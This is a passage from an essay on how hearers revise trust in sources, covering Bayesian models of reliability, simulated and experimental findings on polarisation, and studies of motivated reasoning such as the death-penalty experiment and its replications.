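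One implausible answer can justify a large loss of trust. Suppose 1,000 strangers each answer a different yes-or-no question, and the true answer is yes for one question in 100. Of the strangers, 800 are reliable and 200 answer at random. The reliable ones give 8 yeses, all true. The random ones give 100 yeses, of which one is true by luck. Only 8 of the 108 people who said yes are reliable, so the walker would be right to suspect any one of them.

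The argument works only if the prior is sound. Suppose wolves have returned and the walker's 1% prior reflects only her ignorance. Then an honest man who tells her he has seen one loses her trust, and she ignores his warning about the bridge, which she would have believed if he hadn't mentioned the wolves.

The fall in trust also depends heavily on *a*. A value of one half is plausible for a yes-or-no question, but less so for a story that someone volunteers, since an unreliable person could have told many other stories. If unreliable strangers bring up wolves only one time in 100, then *h* and *a* are equal and trust in the man stays at 0.80. His report becomes much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 401, and raises the probability of wolves from 1% to 80%. The newspaper in Price's lottery kept its credibility for the same reason. A hearer who trusts a witness less because of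 an odd story therefore needs some idea of how often unreliable people tell that story.

### More reports on the same claim

The walker is right to apply her lowered trust to what the man says about the bridge, but wrong to apply it again to the wolves. Suppose she asks about wolves again the next day, and that an unreliable man would answer at random each time. The probability of two yeses is 0.85 if there are wolves and 0.05 if there are none, a likelihood ratio of 17, so the probability of wolves rises from 1% to about 15%. If she instead starts the second day from her new belief of 8% and her new trust of 0.07, she arrives at less than 10%. She has double counted the improbability of wolves, using it first to lower her trust in the man and then using that lower trust as a further reason to doubt the wolves.

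Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) discuss this choice in *Formal models of source reliability*. Only the first method, which considers all the reports together, gives the right answer whatever order they come in. But it requires the hearer to remember every past report and redo the calculation each time, so Merdes and her colleagues think real people can hardly avoid the second method. The first method also has an odd consequence in Bovens and Hartmann's model. If the man says yes, then no, then yes, he cannot be perfectly reliable, so the walker must dismiss everything he has said and return to her prior.

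A source can regain trust if independent witnesses agree with it. With the same numbers and a claim given a 1% chance of being true, trust in the first witness falls from 0.80 to 0.07 after that witness's report. It rises to 0.40 when a second witness says the same, 0.78 with a third and 0.88 with a fourth. The psychologist Jens Koed Madsen and colleagues tested for this U-shaped pattern and found that people lower their trust at first, then raise it after further reports. Their participants also gave less credit to agreement between sources that shared a background.

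Agreement on an odd claim can be more convincing than agreement on an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose a detective gives each of two independent witnesses only a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable witness names a suspect at random. If there are two equally likely suspects, one witness raises the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 50% to 60%, and a second witness who names the same suspect raises it to 69%. If there are 100 equally likely suspects, the first witness raises it from 1% to 21%, but the second raises it to 87%, because two random guesses would seldom agree.

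### Sources that seem worse than random

The least trustworthy source in Bovens and Hartmann's model is no worse than a coin toss. The philosopher Erik Olsson's model allows every degree of reliability from always right to always wrong, and the hearer spreads their probability over all of them. Suppose the hearer initially expects the source to be right two times in three. One claim with a prior of 1% lowers this expected reliability to about 0.50, so the source's next statement is not evidence either way. A second, unrelated claim with the same prior lowers it to about 0.40. From then on, the hearer treats whatever the source says as evidence for the opposite.

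*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) treats partial trust more generally. The hearer acts as if the evidence were a blend, with some weight on its stated accuracy and the rest on another kind of evidence. The man outside the café, for example, is a blend of a perfect witness with weight 0.8 and a coin with weight 0.2. The paper's theorems specify when a hearer who seems to break Bayes' rule is actually applying it to such a blend. So a hearer who discounts testimony need not be reasoning badly, though it would be suspicious if they gave the coin more weight whenever the testimony was unwelcome.

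### Simulated hearers who judge sources by agreement

Judging sources by whether they agree with one's own beliefs could lead to worse beliefs than some simpler rule, even though it seems sensible. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested this by computer simulation. Each simulated hearer received ten reports from one source about whether a claim was true, and used Olsson's model to revise both belief in the claim and trust in the source after every report. The source's true reliability and the base rate (how often the claim was true across runs) each ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 1,000 runs for each combination. The hearer initially expected the source to be right two times in three.

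The researchers compared this hearer with one whose trust stayed at 0.66 and with an ideal hearer who knew the source's true reliability. They scored each hearer by the squared distance between their final belief and the truth. Merdes and colleagues later added a hearer who used Bovens and Hartmann's model to revise belief and trust after each report.

When the hearers began at 50% on the claim, both kinds that revised their trust were about as accurate as the one that never did. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, report that the Olsson hearer was slightly worse with good sources. None of the hearers could detect a habitual liar. A hearer that begins with mild trust believes the first few lies, and later lies then agree with what it believes, so its trust in the liar grows.

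Some hearers instead knew the base rate and used it as their prior. This helped the Olsson hearer when sources were wrong more often than right. But when the source was very reliable and the base rate was extreme, the Olsson hearer did worse than the hearer with fixed trust, and worse than it did without knowing the base rate. To see why, Merdes and colleagues simulated a hearer who ignored every report and always answered with the base rate. At extreme base rates, the trust-revising hearers behaved almost the same way.

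This result is discouraging because judging sources by agreement left the hearer almost unable to learn of rare events from good witnesses, even though its prior was correct on average in these runs. The comparison slightly favours the hearer with fixed trust, because its guess of 0.66 was reasonable for many of the sources. Merdes (2018) concludes in the notes to his published simulation code, *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, that revising trust can beat a fixed guess if the hearer's background knowledge is accurate enough.

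Von Sydow and colleagues also put 50 simulated hearers in a network, where they received evidence about a claim and passed on their opinions once they were confident enough. The claim was always true. Hearers who revised their trust moved towards the truth faster at first, but when the evidence was right only 66% of the time, hearers with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs the trust-revising hearers split into opposed camps that stayed apart. Each camp had come to regard the other as worse than random, so hearing the other side's opinion strengthened its own. The hearers had no wishes or loyalties, so motivated reasoning cannot explain the split.

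### Whether people lower their trust after a surprising claim

*The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people judge sources this way. In one experiment, 131 people, most of them recruited through Lund University in Sweden, read about someone such as Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, and rated his reliability from 0 to 10. They then read a claim he had made and rated him again. Some read that Michael recommended drinking plenty of fluids for a severe cough, and others read that he recommended valium. Ratings rose by about 0.45 points on average after expected claims and fell by about 1.1 points after unexpected ones.

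A repeat with 79 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk found a similar rise after expected claims, but the fall after unexpected claims was only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from no change. This may be because the group did not find the "unexpected" claims very unexpected. In a companion experiment on the same site, people rated how convincing those claims were before hearing who had made them. The average was 4.3 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the Swedish sample. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a claim near the middle of the scale should hardly affect trust.

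The third experiment is closest to the case of the wolves and the bridge. Across two samples totalling 416 people, some participants first read that Michael had told someone something expected or unexpected about coughs. All of them then read his claim that a new medicine, Fluentem, could prevent heart attacks and strokes, and rated how convincing it was. Nobody asked them about his reliability. They rated the claim about Fluentem 0.64 points lower when his earlier statement was unexpected than when it was expected. So the loss of trust carries over to a new subject, even when nothing draws attention to it. It is unclear how much of the difference came from a penalty for surprising statements and how much from a reward for expected ones, because neither group differed clearly enough from people who had read no earlier statement.

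Participants also treated some sources as worse than random. Hearing a claim from an unreliable source, such as Michael when he was described as a drug addict, lowered belief in the claim by 0.7 points in the Swedish sample and 1.7 points in the Mechanical Turk sample. This fits Olsson's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. But ratings on a ten-point scale show only the direction in which people revise their trust, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people lower it too much.

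Researchers have begun to run similar tests on AI agents. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model rates the soundness of another agent's judgment before and after that agent gives its opinion. The experimenters vary how often the two have agreed and how firmly the model holds its own view. They then compare 712 changes in the model's trust in the other agent with a formula based on its existing trust and its conviction.

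### How two reasonable people can move apart

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a single report affirming a claim always raises the claim's probability unless the hearer has no trust in the source. Two hearers can still come to disagree about which source to trust when sources conflict. Suppose both trust two strangers at 0.8, but one hearer puts a claim at 90% and the other puts it at 10%. If the first stranger affirms the claim and the second denies it, the reports cancel out and neither hearer's opinion of the claim changes. But each hearer still trusts the stranger who agreed with them at 0.80, and now trusts the other at 0.09.

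The same strangers then disagree about a second, unrelated claim, which both hearers had put at 50%. The hearer who sided with the first stranger now puts it at 86%, and the other hearer puts it at 14%. The hearers now disagree sharply, even though they heard the same reports and made no mistake in the calculation.

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out more generally when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If they agree about how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, it must move them in the same direction, whatever their priors. They can move in opposite directions only if the meaning of the evidence depends on something else that they disagree about. In one example, two doctors see the same high cholesterol result, which points to one disease if the patient's blood sugar is low and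 to another if it is high. Each doctor becomes surer of their original diagnosis because they had made different assumptions about the patient's blood sugar.

Jern and colleagues use this idea to reinterpret the experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study on each side and became more extreme. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, but also 80% sure that most experts disagree. She assumes that studies are right 90% of the time if the experts are right, but that if the experts are wrong, their bias makes studies no better than a coin toss. She therefore thinks the study against deterrence is probably a product of that bias, and reading both studies raises her confidence in deterrence from 80% to about 88%. For an opponent with the opposite assumptions, it falls from 20% to about 12%. Jern and colleagues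 don't claim that the participants thought this way, only that the results can't rule it out. *Rational Irrationality* applies similar networks of probabilities to polarisation over climate change.

Their own experiment gave 417 people a medical puzzle with two classes of disease, a chart of how common each disease was, and two conflicting test results. In one condition, the result that went against the likelier class indicated a very rare disease. That result was probably false, so people should have become surer of their first diagnosis. In another condition, it indicated a fairly common disease, so they should have become less sure. Among people who also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became surer in the first condition, compared with 22% in a control condition. In the second condition, 63% became less sure, compared with 39% in the control. Prior beliefs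 therefore influenced people in the predicted direction, but many did not give the answer the calculation required. When people didn't have to choose between the tests, the most common response in the first condition was to become less sure.

People can also think less of the other side's arguments without becoming more polarised. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, had 124 students read arguments on issues such as animal testing and assisted suicide. The students gave higher ratings to arguments they already agreed with. On average, their opinions still moved towards the side whose arguments they had read, and did not move after an even mixture.

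The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that these models cannot explain why people can often predict which way their opinions will move. Under the standard Bayesian rules, a person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Before the walker asks about wolves, for example, she knows that a yes would lower her trust from 0.80 to 0.07. She expects a no about 89% of the time, which would raise her trust to 0.89, so the weighted average is still 0.80. Yet people sort themselves into ideological groups, as Dorst notes in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, and their opinions then tend to follow a foreseeable path. Under the standard rules, a reader who is sure that a month with a rival newspaper will lower her trust in it ought to have lowered it already. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, so he concludes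 that the rules are too strict. A defender of the rules would conclude instead that the reader is making a mistake.

### What a track record changes

The hearers in these models use their own opinions to judge the source. Hahn and her colleagues contrast this with judging by outcomes, as when a clinic compares pregnancy test results with who later turns out to be pregnant. A hearer who knows how often a source has been right can judge its reliability from that record instead of guessing it from the plausibility of the latest claim.

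Even an incomplete track record greatly reduces the effect of one implausible claim. In Olsson's model, one claim with a prior probability of 1% cut a stranger's expected reliability from 0.67 to 0.50. If the hearer has checked 100 of the source's earlier reports and found 90 correct, expected reliability starts at about 0.89, and the same claim lowers it by less than 0.01. If the two hearers who disagreed about the strangers had both seen such a record for each stranger, the probability each gave the second claim would have stayed within about two percentage points of 50%.

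A speaker's record must be based on something other than the hearer's opinion. Collins and colleagues observe that their participants did not know whether the surprising claims were false. They responded to the record they expected Michael to have rather than to any record he had. Someone who says that a newspaper has been wrong for years may mean only that it has disagreed with them for years. A useful test is whether someone on the other side would accept the same list of errors.

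Von Sydow and colleagues raise the deeper difficulty that judging by outcomes treats the outcome itself as certain. Nobody observes a pregnancy directly in the early weeks, and even the final observation needs some interpretation. In practice this matters little for pregnancy tests, but it matters a great deal on subjects where the two sides cannot agree that even one case is settled. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model of trust solves the problem without a record of past success.

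A hearer may still be able to test the source on questions with known answers. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, include such calibration among the ways to get support for a hypothesis from an instrument that may be faulty. The walker could ask the man outside the café when the last bus leaves and check his answer against the timetable. That would show whether he answers at random, but a man who knows the buses may still mistake a large dog for a wolf. Showing him photographs of both would be a better test.

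## Experiments on how people examine unwelcome evidence

The simulated hearers in the last section had no wishes, and some of them still split into opposed camps. Real hearers often hope that a claim is true or false. Motivated reasoning is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, not only by a wish to be accurate. Psychologists have tested for it for decades, and their experiments leave little doubt that people are more critical of evidence they dislike. It is much less clear that the dislike causes this, because people often have some reason to think the evidence is mistaken.

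### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, tested how people who disagree respond to the same mixed evidence. They questioned 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One of the studies followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method supported deterrence from student to student, so neither conclusion had the better method overall.

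Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the procedure, describe it in detail in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. The students saw each study in two stages. First they read a card with only the result and said how much it had changed their minds. Then they read how the researchers had done the study, what critics said about it and how the researchers replied. In one version that Guess and Coppock adapted, the murder rate was higher in the state with the death penalty in eight of ten pairs of neighbouring states. Critics objected that a different ten pairs might show the opposite, and the researchers replied that they had tried another ten and found the same result in seven. After reading all this, the students rated the study from −8 to 8, explained their ratings in writing and again reported any change of mind.

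Supporters of the death penalty rated the persuasiveness of the study that found deterrence at 1.4 and that of the other study at −1.8. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and 0.1, respectively. Ratings of how well the researchers had carried out the studies followed the same pattern.

After reading only a study's results, both groups said their views had moved towards those results. Supporters reported becoming 0.7 points less favourable to the death penalty when they saw the unwelcome result. But after they had also read the study's details and criticisms of it, they reported being 0.7 points more favourable. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour and opponents 1.7 points further against, although the two studies together favoured neither side.

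### "Can I believe this?"

According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. It is easy to answer yes to the first question, since there is some evidence for almost anything, but hard to answer yes to the second, since almost all evidence has a weakness. Ziva Kunda pointed out in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. In the death-penalty experiment, participants could build one from the critics' remarks.

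In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested the idea by letting people decide when they had seen enough evidence. In one experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with mostly unflattering information about him. Participants who liked him kept turning cards in search of something good. Those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", according to an article by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert that Decision Science News quotes. Stopping early need not be a mistake, but it is one when the person is more confident than those few cards justify, for example as sure after three unflattering cards about an enemy as after ten about a friend.

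In another of Ditto and Lopez's experiments, summarised by Edwards and Smith, participants tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that supposedly made people prone to disorders of the pancreas. The deficiency was fictitious and the researchers had rigged the test, which they said could take from ten seconds to two minutes. People who seemed to have the deficiency took about 30 seconds longer to decide that the test had finished than people who seemed healthy. They also rated the test as less accurate and were more likely to think of other explanations for the result.

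Edwards and Smith's experiments examined what people do with the extra time they spend on unwelcome arguments. In the first, 54 students at the University of Michigan read pairs of short arguments on seven issues about which they had given their opinions weeks earlier. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might die, and its counterpart was that it should be kept because an executed person commits no more crimes. The instructions were to judge only whether the conclusion followed from the premise. On five of the seven issues, the students still judged arguments against their own view to be much weaker, often about half as strong, and spent longer reading them. The exceptions were the execution of murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, the two issues on which students reported knowing least. When the students later listed their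 thoughts about the conclusions, they generally listed more for the unwelcome ones, and most of these were attempts at refutation.

The second experiment used 85 students at Brown University who all knew a moderate amount about the death penalty. They read only the argument about innocent people. Supporters of the death penalty again found it weak. Those who felt strongly about the issue found it weaker and produced more refutations than those whose opinion was just as extreme but less emotional. They also listed the same objection in different words more often, even though the instructions had asked for distinct thoughts.

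Taber and Lodge (2006) thought that arguments like these were too tame to arouse much feeling, so for *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* they took theirs from real campaign groups and political parties. In two studies, 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University read about gun control and affirmative action. The researchers repeatedly urged them to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students. In one task, each student could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, labelled with sources such as the National Rifle Association. The most politically knowledgeable third of the students chose their own side's arguments 70–75% of the time.

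In another task, the students rated four arguments for each side. On average they spent only a second or two longer on the ones they disagreed with. The best informed and those with the strongest opinions spent four to seven seconds longer, or 25–50% more time. Students in the second study also wrote down their thoughts, and what they wrote about opposing arguments was almost entirely critical. Those who knew little, or had weak opinions, showed hardly any bias in their ratings. Taber and Lodge think these students lacked the motive and the knowledge to defend an opinion, not that they were fairer.

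### Which results have held up

Guess and Coppock repeated the death-penalty experiment online in 2014 with 118 people, using the same questions. Their results were remarkably similar.

| Average on the scale from −8 to 8 | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of the study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
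| Persuasiveness of the study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Self-reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

The first two rows show that people rate a study by its conclusion, a finding that has held up well. The last row is the famous result that mixed evidence drives people further apart, which has held up much less well. It depends on people's own reports of how their minds had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication has found polarisation when researchers asked for people's opinions before and after the experiment and calculated the change themselves. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found in four studies that people's ratings of essays depended heavily on their views, but they too observed polarisation in the change that people reported. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 paper by Deanna Kuhn and Joseph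 Lao, counted a shift as genuine polarisation only if someone moved from a moderate position to a more extreme one, and found that such shifts were infrequent.

The original experiment also had no control group. Every student read both studies, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of either one. The 118 people in the replication were part of a larger experiment in which Guess and Coppock randomly assigned 686 people to different mixtures of favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive studies. Each favourable study raised liberals' belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and each unfavourable study lowered conservatives' belief by about 0.5 points. Both groups therefore changed their beliefs in the direction supported by evidence they presumably disliked. Support for the death penalty itself changed less. By the figures in the paper's *Errata*, replacing two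 unfavourable studies with two favourable ones would raise support by 0.68 points among people already in favour and by only 0.23 among opponents.

In another experiment by Guess and Coppock, 2,122 Americans answered questions about gun control in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando. About 69% of those who saw no evidence supported stricter laws. Support was 72% among people who saw an invented study in which states with strict gun laws had less gun violence, and 62% among those who saw one with the opposite result. Guess and Coppock looked for groups whose views moved against the evidence and found one weak sign of this, among people who cared little about gun control. It disappeared when they corrected for the number of comparisons. They caution that a few people may still react against the evidence even if the average doesn't show it.

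Researchers have also had trouble reproducing a related effect, in which correcting a false belief strengthens it. In an early study, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became surer that it had them. Wood and Porter, in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired.

Taber and Lodge did find polarisation when they compared opinions before and after. Among the best-informed third of students who rated arguments about affirmative action, opinions became about 27% more extreme on average. Opinions also hardened among students with strong views and those who rated the arguments most one-sidedly, but not among the rest. Each of these groups had only about 40 people, and the study had no comparison group that read nothing. This fits Kuhn and Lao's conclusion that polarisation happens but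 is not the usual outcome, and it seems that most people can think badly of a study and still learn something from it.

### The objection that unwelcome evidence is unexpected

People who support the death penalty mostly believe that it works. If they read that it doesn't, the news is unwelcome, but it also contradicts what they thought they knew. Someone who cared only about the truth might doubt it too. The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised this objection against research on opinions about climate change, and Ben Tappin and colleagues raised it against experiments on political reasoning more generally. The full argument runs as follows:

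1. In most of these experiments, the evidence that participants don't want to be true is also evidence for something that they think is false.
2. Some studies are flawed in ways that a reader can't see, and flawed studies are more likely than sound ones to reach false conclusions.
3. So a reader who thinks a conclusion is false has reason to suspect a hidden flaw, whether or not the reader minds the conclusion.
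4. Readers with opposite beliefs will therefore rate the same study differently even if they have no wishes at all.
5. So a difference in ratings does not by itself show motivated reasoning.

Bovens and Hartmann's model of a source that is either reliable or random shows how large this innocent difference can be. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and thinks that 80% of studies are sound and the rest are no better than a coin toss. After reading one study, the reader should think it 86% likely to be sound if it found deterrence and 62% likely if it found none. A reader who is 80% sure of the opposite should reverse the two figures. Reading one study on each side should make neither reader more extreme, because each study has a likelihood ratio of 9 in its own direction and the two cancel. These readers disagree about the studies without moving further apart,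 which is roughly the pattern that has replicated.

However, the reader should count this doubt only once, because the ratio of 9 already allows for the chance that a study is flawed. Suppose the first reader rates the welcome study as 86% likely to be sound and the unwelcome one as 62%, judging each by its conclusion alone, and then uses those ratings to decide how much weight the studies deserve. The welcome study's ratio rises to about 14 and the unwelcome one's falls to about 4. The reader's confidence in deterrence then rises from 80% to 93%, although the evidence should have left it unchanged. A reader can double count in this way without wanting the death penalty to work.

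The objection also partly applies to the saliva test. Students who felt well had reason to think they were healthy. Suppose that one student in ten has a deficiency and that the test is wrong one time in ten, whether or not a student has it. A favourable result is right about 99% of the time, but an unfavourable one is right only half the time, so it would be sensible for a student with an unfavourable result to wait a little longer and question the test.

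An experiment by Kunda, which Edwards and Smith also describe, is harder to explain by differences in prior beliefs. Men and women read an argument that caffeine causes fibrocystic disease, which they were told affects only women. The women found the argument weaker than the men did. It's hard to see why the two groups would have started with different beliefs about caffeine, though they had very different reasons to care. Still, the women may have known more about the subject, for example from friends who drank coffee and were well.

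Edwards and Smith partly accept the objection. They say that looking for a flaw takes effort, so it is worth doing only when a flaw is likely. If being misled is ten times as bad as the trouble of checking, and checking always finds the flaw, then checking is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is above 10%. A reader who puts the chance at 5% for a welcome argument and 50% for an unwelcome one should check only the second.

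Edwards and Smith's own results don't fully fit this defence. Whether a conclusion follows from its premise doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true, so the students should have been able to set their opinions aside when answering. Edwards and Smith also point out that repeating an objection in new words doesn't make an argument any worse. And students with equally extreme opinions differed according to how strongly they felt, which suggests that emotion had its own effect but doesn't establish it, because the researchers measured people's feelings and did not assign them. Also, "the death penalty should be abolished" is a judgment about what to do, and an extreme opinion about it is not the same as a high prior probability.

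### Kelly on what the extra scrutiny finds

The reader in the calculation marked a study down because of its result, without finding anything wrong with it. Kelly defends readers who do look for flaws. He observes that participants in the polarisation experiments paid more attention to the unwelcome study than to the welcome one, and he cites Gilovich's judgment that their criticisms were largely appropriate. He therefore thinks they resembled the Cebes who found a real equivocation in the argument, rather than the Cebes who rejected it only because of its conclusion.

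Kelly makes a similar point about explanations. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a much lower murder rate than a neighbouring state without it. A believer in deterrence attributes the difference to the penalty and looks no further. A doubter looks for another explanation, and may notice that the first state has fewer large cities. The doubter should then give the figures less weight than the believer does, because how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations a person knows about. Kelly's historical example is Darwin's theory of evolution. Once people had heard of it, the fit between animals and their surroundings gave less support to the idea of a designer, even for someone with no reason yet to prefer Darwin's theory.

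An example with numbers shows how this can move two people's beliefs further apart. Suppose the believer thinks a gap of that size has a 60% chance of appearing if the death penalty deters and a 20% chance if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. The doubter, having thought of the cities, raises the 20% to 40%, which cuts the ratio to 1.5. Both then read an equally strong study on the other side, and only the believer finds a rival explanation. If the believer started at 80% on deterrence and the doubter at 20%, they end at 89% and 11%. They move apart even though both rival explanations are genuine, because each person looked for one in only one of the studies.

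Kelly holds that a belief can be reasonable given the flaws and rival explanations a person knows of. This seems right about each judgment on its own, but it depends on the person having found real flaws. The students who listed the same objection several times had found at most one flaw. An objection such as the number of large cities might apply to any comparison of neighbouring states, including one that supports the reader's own side. In the death-penalty experiment, such a comparison supported deterrence for some students and opposed it for others, and on average students rated the method higher when it supported their own view.

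### Judging a study before seeing its result

Blinded evaluation means judging the quality of evidence before learning which conclusion it supports. Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto used it to separate the effect of a study's result on people's judgments from the effect of its method. In their 2024 paper, *Of preferences and priors*, they report four studies with 4,010 participants in all. Some participants judged a piece of politically relevant research before they knew its result, and others judged the same research after seeing the result.

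The blinded ratings serve as a benchmark. If supporters and opponents of a policy disagree about the research even when blinded, they must have different views about what makes a good study. If they disagree only after seeing the result, the result caused the disagreement. The benchmark can also show whether people rate unwelcome research lower, rate welcome research higher, or do both. The original death-penalty experiment could not distinguish these because it had no neutral rating for comparison.

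Celniker and Ditto also separated what people wanted from what they expected. Celniker's (2022) dissertation on the same method, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, analysed people's support for a policy separately from their belief that it works. Someone may support a policy without being sure that it works, or think it works but oppose it as unfair. Researchers can therefore compare people who have the same expectation but different wishes. In *Of preferences and priors*, preferences and prior beliefs each independently pulled ratings away from the blinded benchmark among people who saw the result first.

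This rules out the explanation that the two sides simply have different standards for research. It also counts strongly against the view that only expectations matter, since preferences had an effect even when the analysis took prior beliefs into account. The effect of prior beliefs is more ambiguous, because a surprising result may be a sign of a hidden error. In the earlier calculation, a blinded reader would rate any study as 80% likely to be sound, and would be right to change this to 62% or 86% on learning the result. But this reasoning applies only to flaws the reader can't see. If the reader is told that a study had 40 participants and no control group, the result doesn't change either fact, and someone who objects to them only when the result is unwelcome is making an isolated demand for rigor.

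Some of the apparent effect of preferences may be an effect of expectations, which questionnaires measure only roughly. Two people may both tick "probably works" when one is 60% sure and the other 85% sure. The surer one is more likely to support the policy, so a difference in expectations can look like a difference in preferences. Better measurement would reduce this problem. The surest remedy would be to assign preferences at random, which is difficult with political loyalties.

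Blinding is a practical safeguard that works whichever explanation is correct. Readers who write down their opinion of the method before seeing the result cannot revise it unnoticed afterward. They can still give a surprising conclusion a low prior, and will find it easier not to count that prior a second time when judging the method.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

If people use their intelligence to defend what they already believe, those who are good with numbers should be the most biased readers of numerical evidence. McKenna and Dunning (2024) tested this in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, using three studies in which 2,799 participants interpreted figures from research on gun control measures.

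Such figures can mislead. Suppose crime fell in 150 of 200 cities that adopted a gun law, and in 54 of 60 cities that didn't. The law looks successful to someone who notices only that 150 is the biggest number. But crime fell in 75% of the cities with the law and 90% of those without it, so the cities without the law did better. On this account, a person who likes the law may stop at the 150, while a person who dislikes it may reach the right answer because the unwelcome first impression led them to work out the percentages.

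McKenna and Dunning found part of what the account predicts. People reached the correct conclusion more often when it suited their politics. But people who were better with numbers or put in more effort were no more biased than others; skill and effort each improved accuracy about equally whether or not the figures suited people's politics. More surprisingly, people were no more likely to find a valid statistical reason for a correct answer when it was welcome, so they reached the additional correct answers for the wrong reasons. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias.

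This is a problem for Kelly's defence, which depends on scrutiny finding real mistakes. It also conflicts with the idea that political bias is mainly a misuse of skill, although Taber and Lodge found more bias among the well informed. Knowing a lot about politics may give people ready-made objections that skill with percentages does not.

The second study found that forced guessing did not explain the pattern. In the third, the reasons people gave, whether valid or not, had some influence on their answers to later scenarios, which would be odd if they had only been stating their political opinion instead of answering the question. McKenna and Dunning call the process "expressive rationalization", in which people find a convenient reason, not necessarily a good one, for the conclusion they prefer.

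The objection from expectations still applies here in a modified form. Someone who finds a table hard to read, and who already believes that gun laws reduce crime, might reasonably guess that the table shows this too. If the belief is true, most accurate tables would. The study compared figures that agreed with people's political preferences with figures that disagreed, and those preferences usually go with beliefs about what works. But the guess is reasonable only if people treat it as a guess and don't then count the table as new support for the belief, since the belief is what led them to read the table that way.

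### Counting anecdotes as evidence

The objection from expectations is strongest where people doubt good evidence. Jettinghoff (2025) also examined how people treat bad evidence, in four studies for *Believe What You Will*, a dissertation at the University of British Columbia. Participants judged whether various pieces of information counted as evidence. They were sceptical of high-quality information that challenged a belief they preferred, as earlier experiments would suggest. But they were also willing to call an anecdote, or the opinion of one person with no expertise, "evidence" when it favoured their side.

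Scott Alexander's "Science Czar" did the same with the six restaurants in Ohio. A strong prior can justify caution about good studies, but not enthusiasm for weak ones. As with the wolves, the likelihood ratio of a stranger's remark doesn't depend on whether the hearer expected it, so equally good anecdotes for and against one's own side should both count as weak evidence, or neither should count.

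People who accept a favourable anecdote as evidence but reject an unfavourable one may be using the word "evidence" loosely, to mean something that gives a true picture. Someone who has heard of many similar cases may reasonably think that the favourable anecdote is typical and the unfavourable one is a fluke. But a judgment about how representative a story is would not be a reason to give a layman's opinion more credit for agreeing with them.

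Jettinghoff also asked people whether it is acceptable for considerations other than accuracy to influence factual beliefs. Many participants approved of letting social, emotional and especially moral goals play a part, although psychologists have usually assumed that people disapprove of this and must therefore deceive themselves about doing it. Only those who approved of social and emotional influences showed a self-serving bias. So telling people they are biased may have little effect on those who don't regard this kind of bias as a fault.

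In the last two experiments in the dissertation, Jettinghoff gave the disapprovers a moral motive. Even participants who said that beliefs should rest only on evidence then began to call favourable anecdotes evidence. This comes closer than most earlier work to changing the wish while leaving the evidence alone. But a moral motive may also change what is at stake. As with the poisoned well, a person can reasonably act on a weak report if ignoring it might do great harm, so calling the report "evidence" may mean that someone ought to act on it. An experimenter could test this by asking participants separately how likely the claim is and whether it is worth acting on. If the moral motive changed only the second answer, it would have altered the standard of proof and not the weight participants gave the anecdote.

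## Scientists and the witnesses of falling stones

For centuries, country people had reported falls of meteorites, which are pieces of stone or metal from space that reach the ground. In the later eighteenth century most European scientists thought these reports were mistaken, but they changed their minds between 1794 and 1803. Later science has settled who was right, which makes this case different from Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment. The researchers had invented the death-penalty studies they showed to students, so nobody could ask whether the students who doubted a study were right.

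### The Lucé stone and the Barbotan statement

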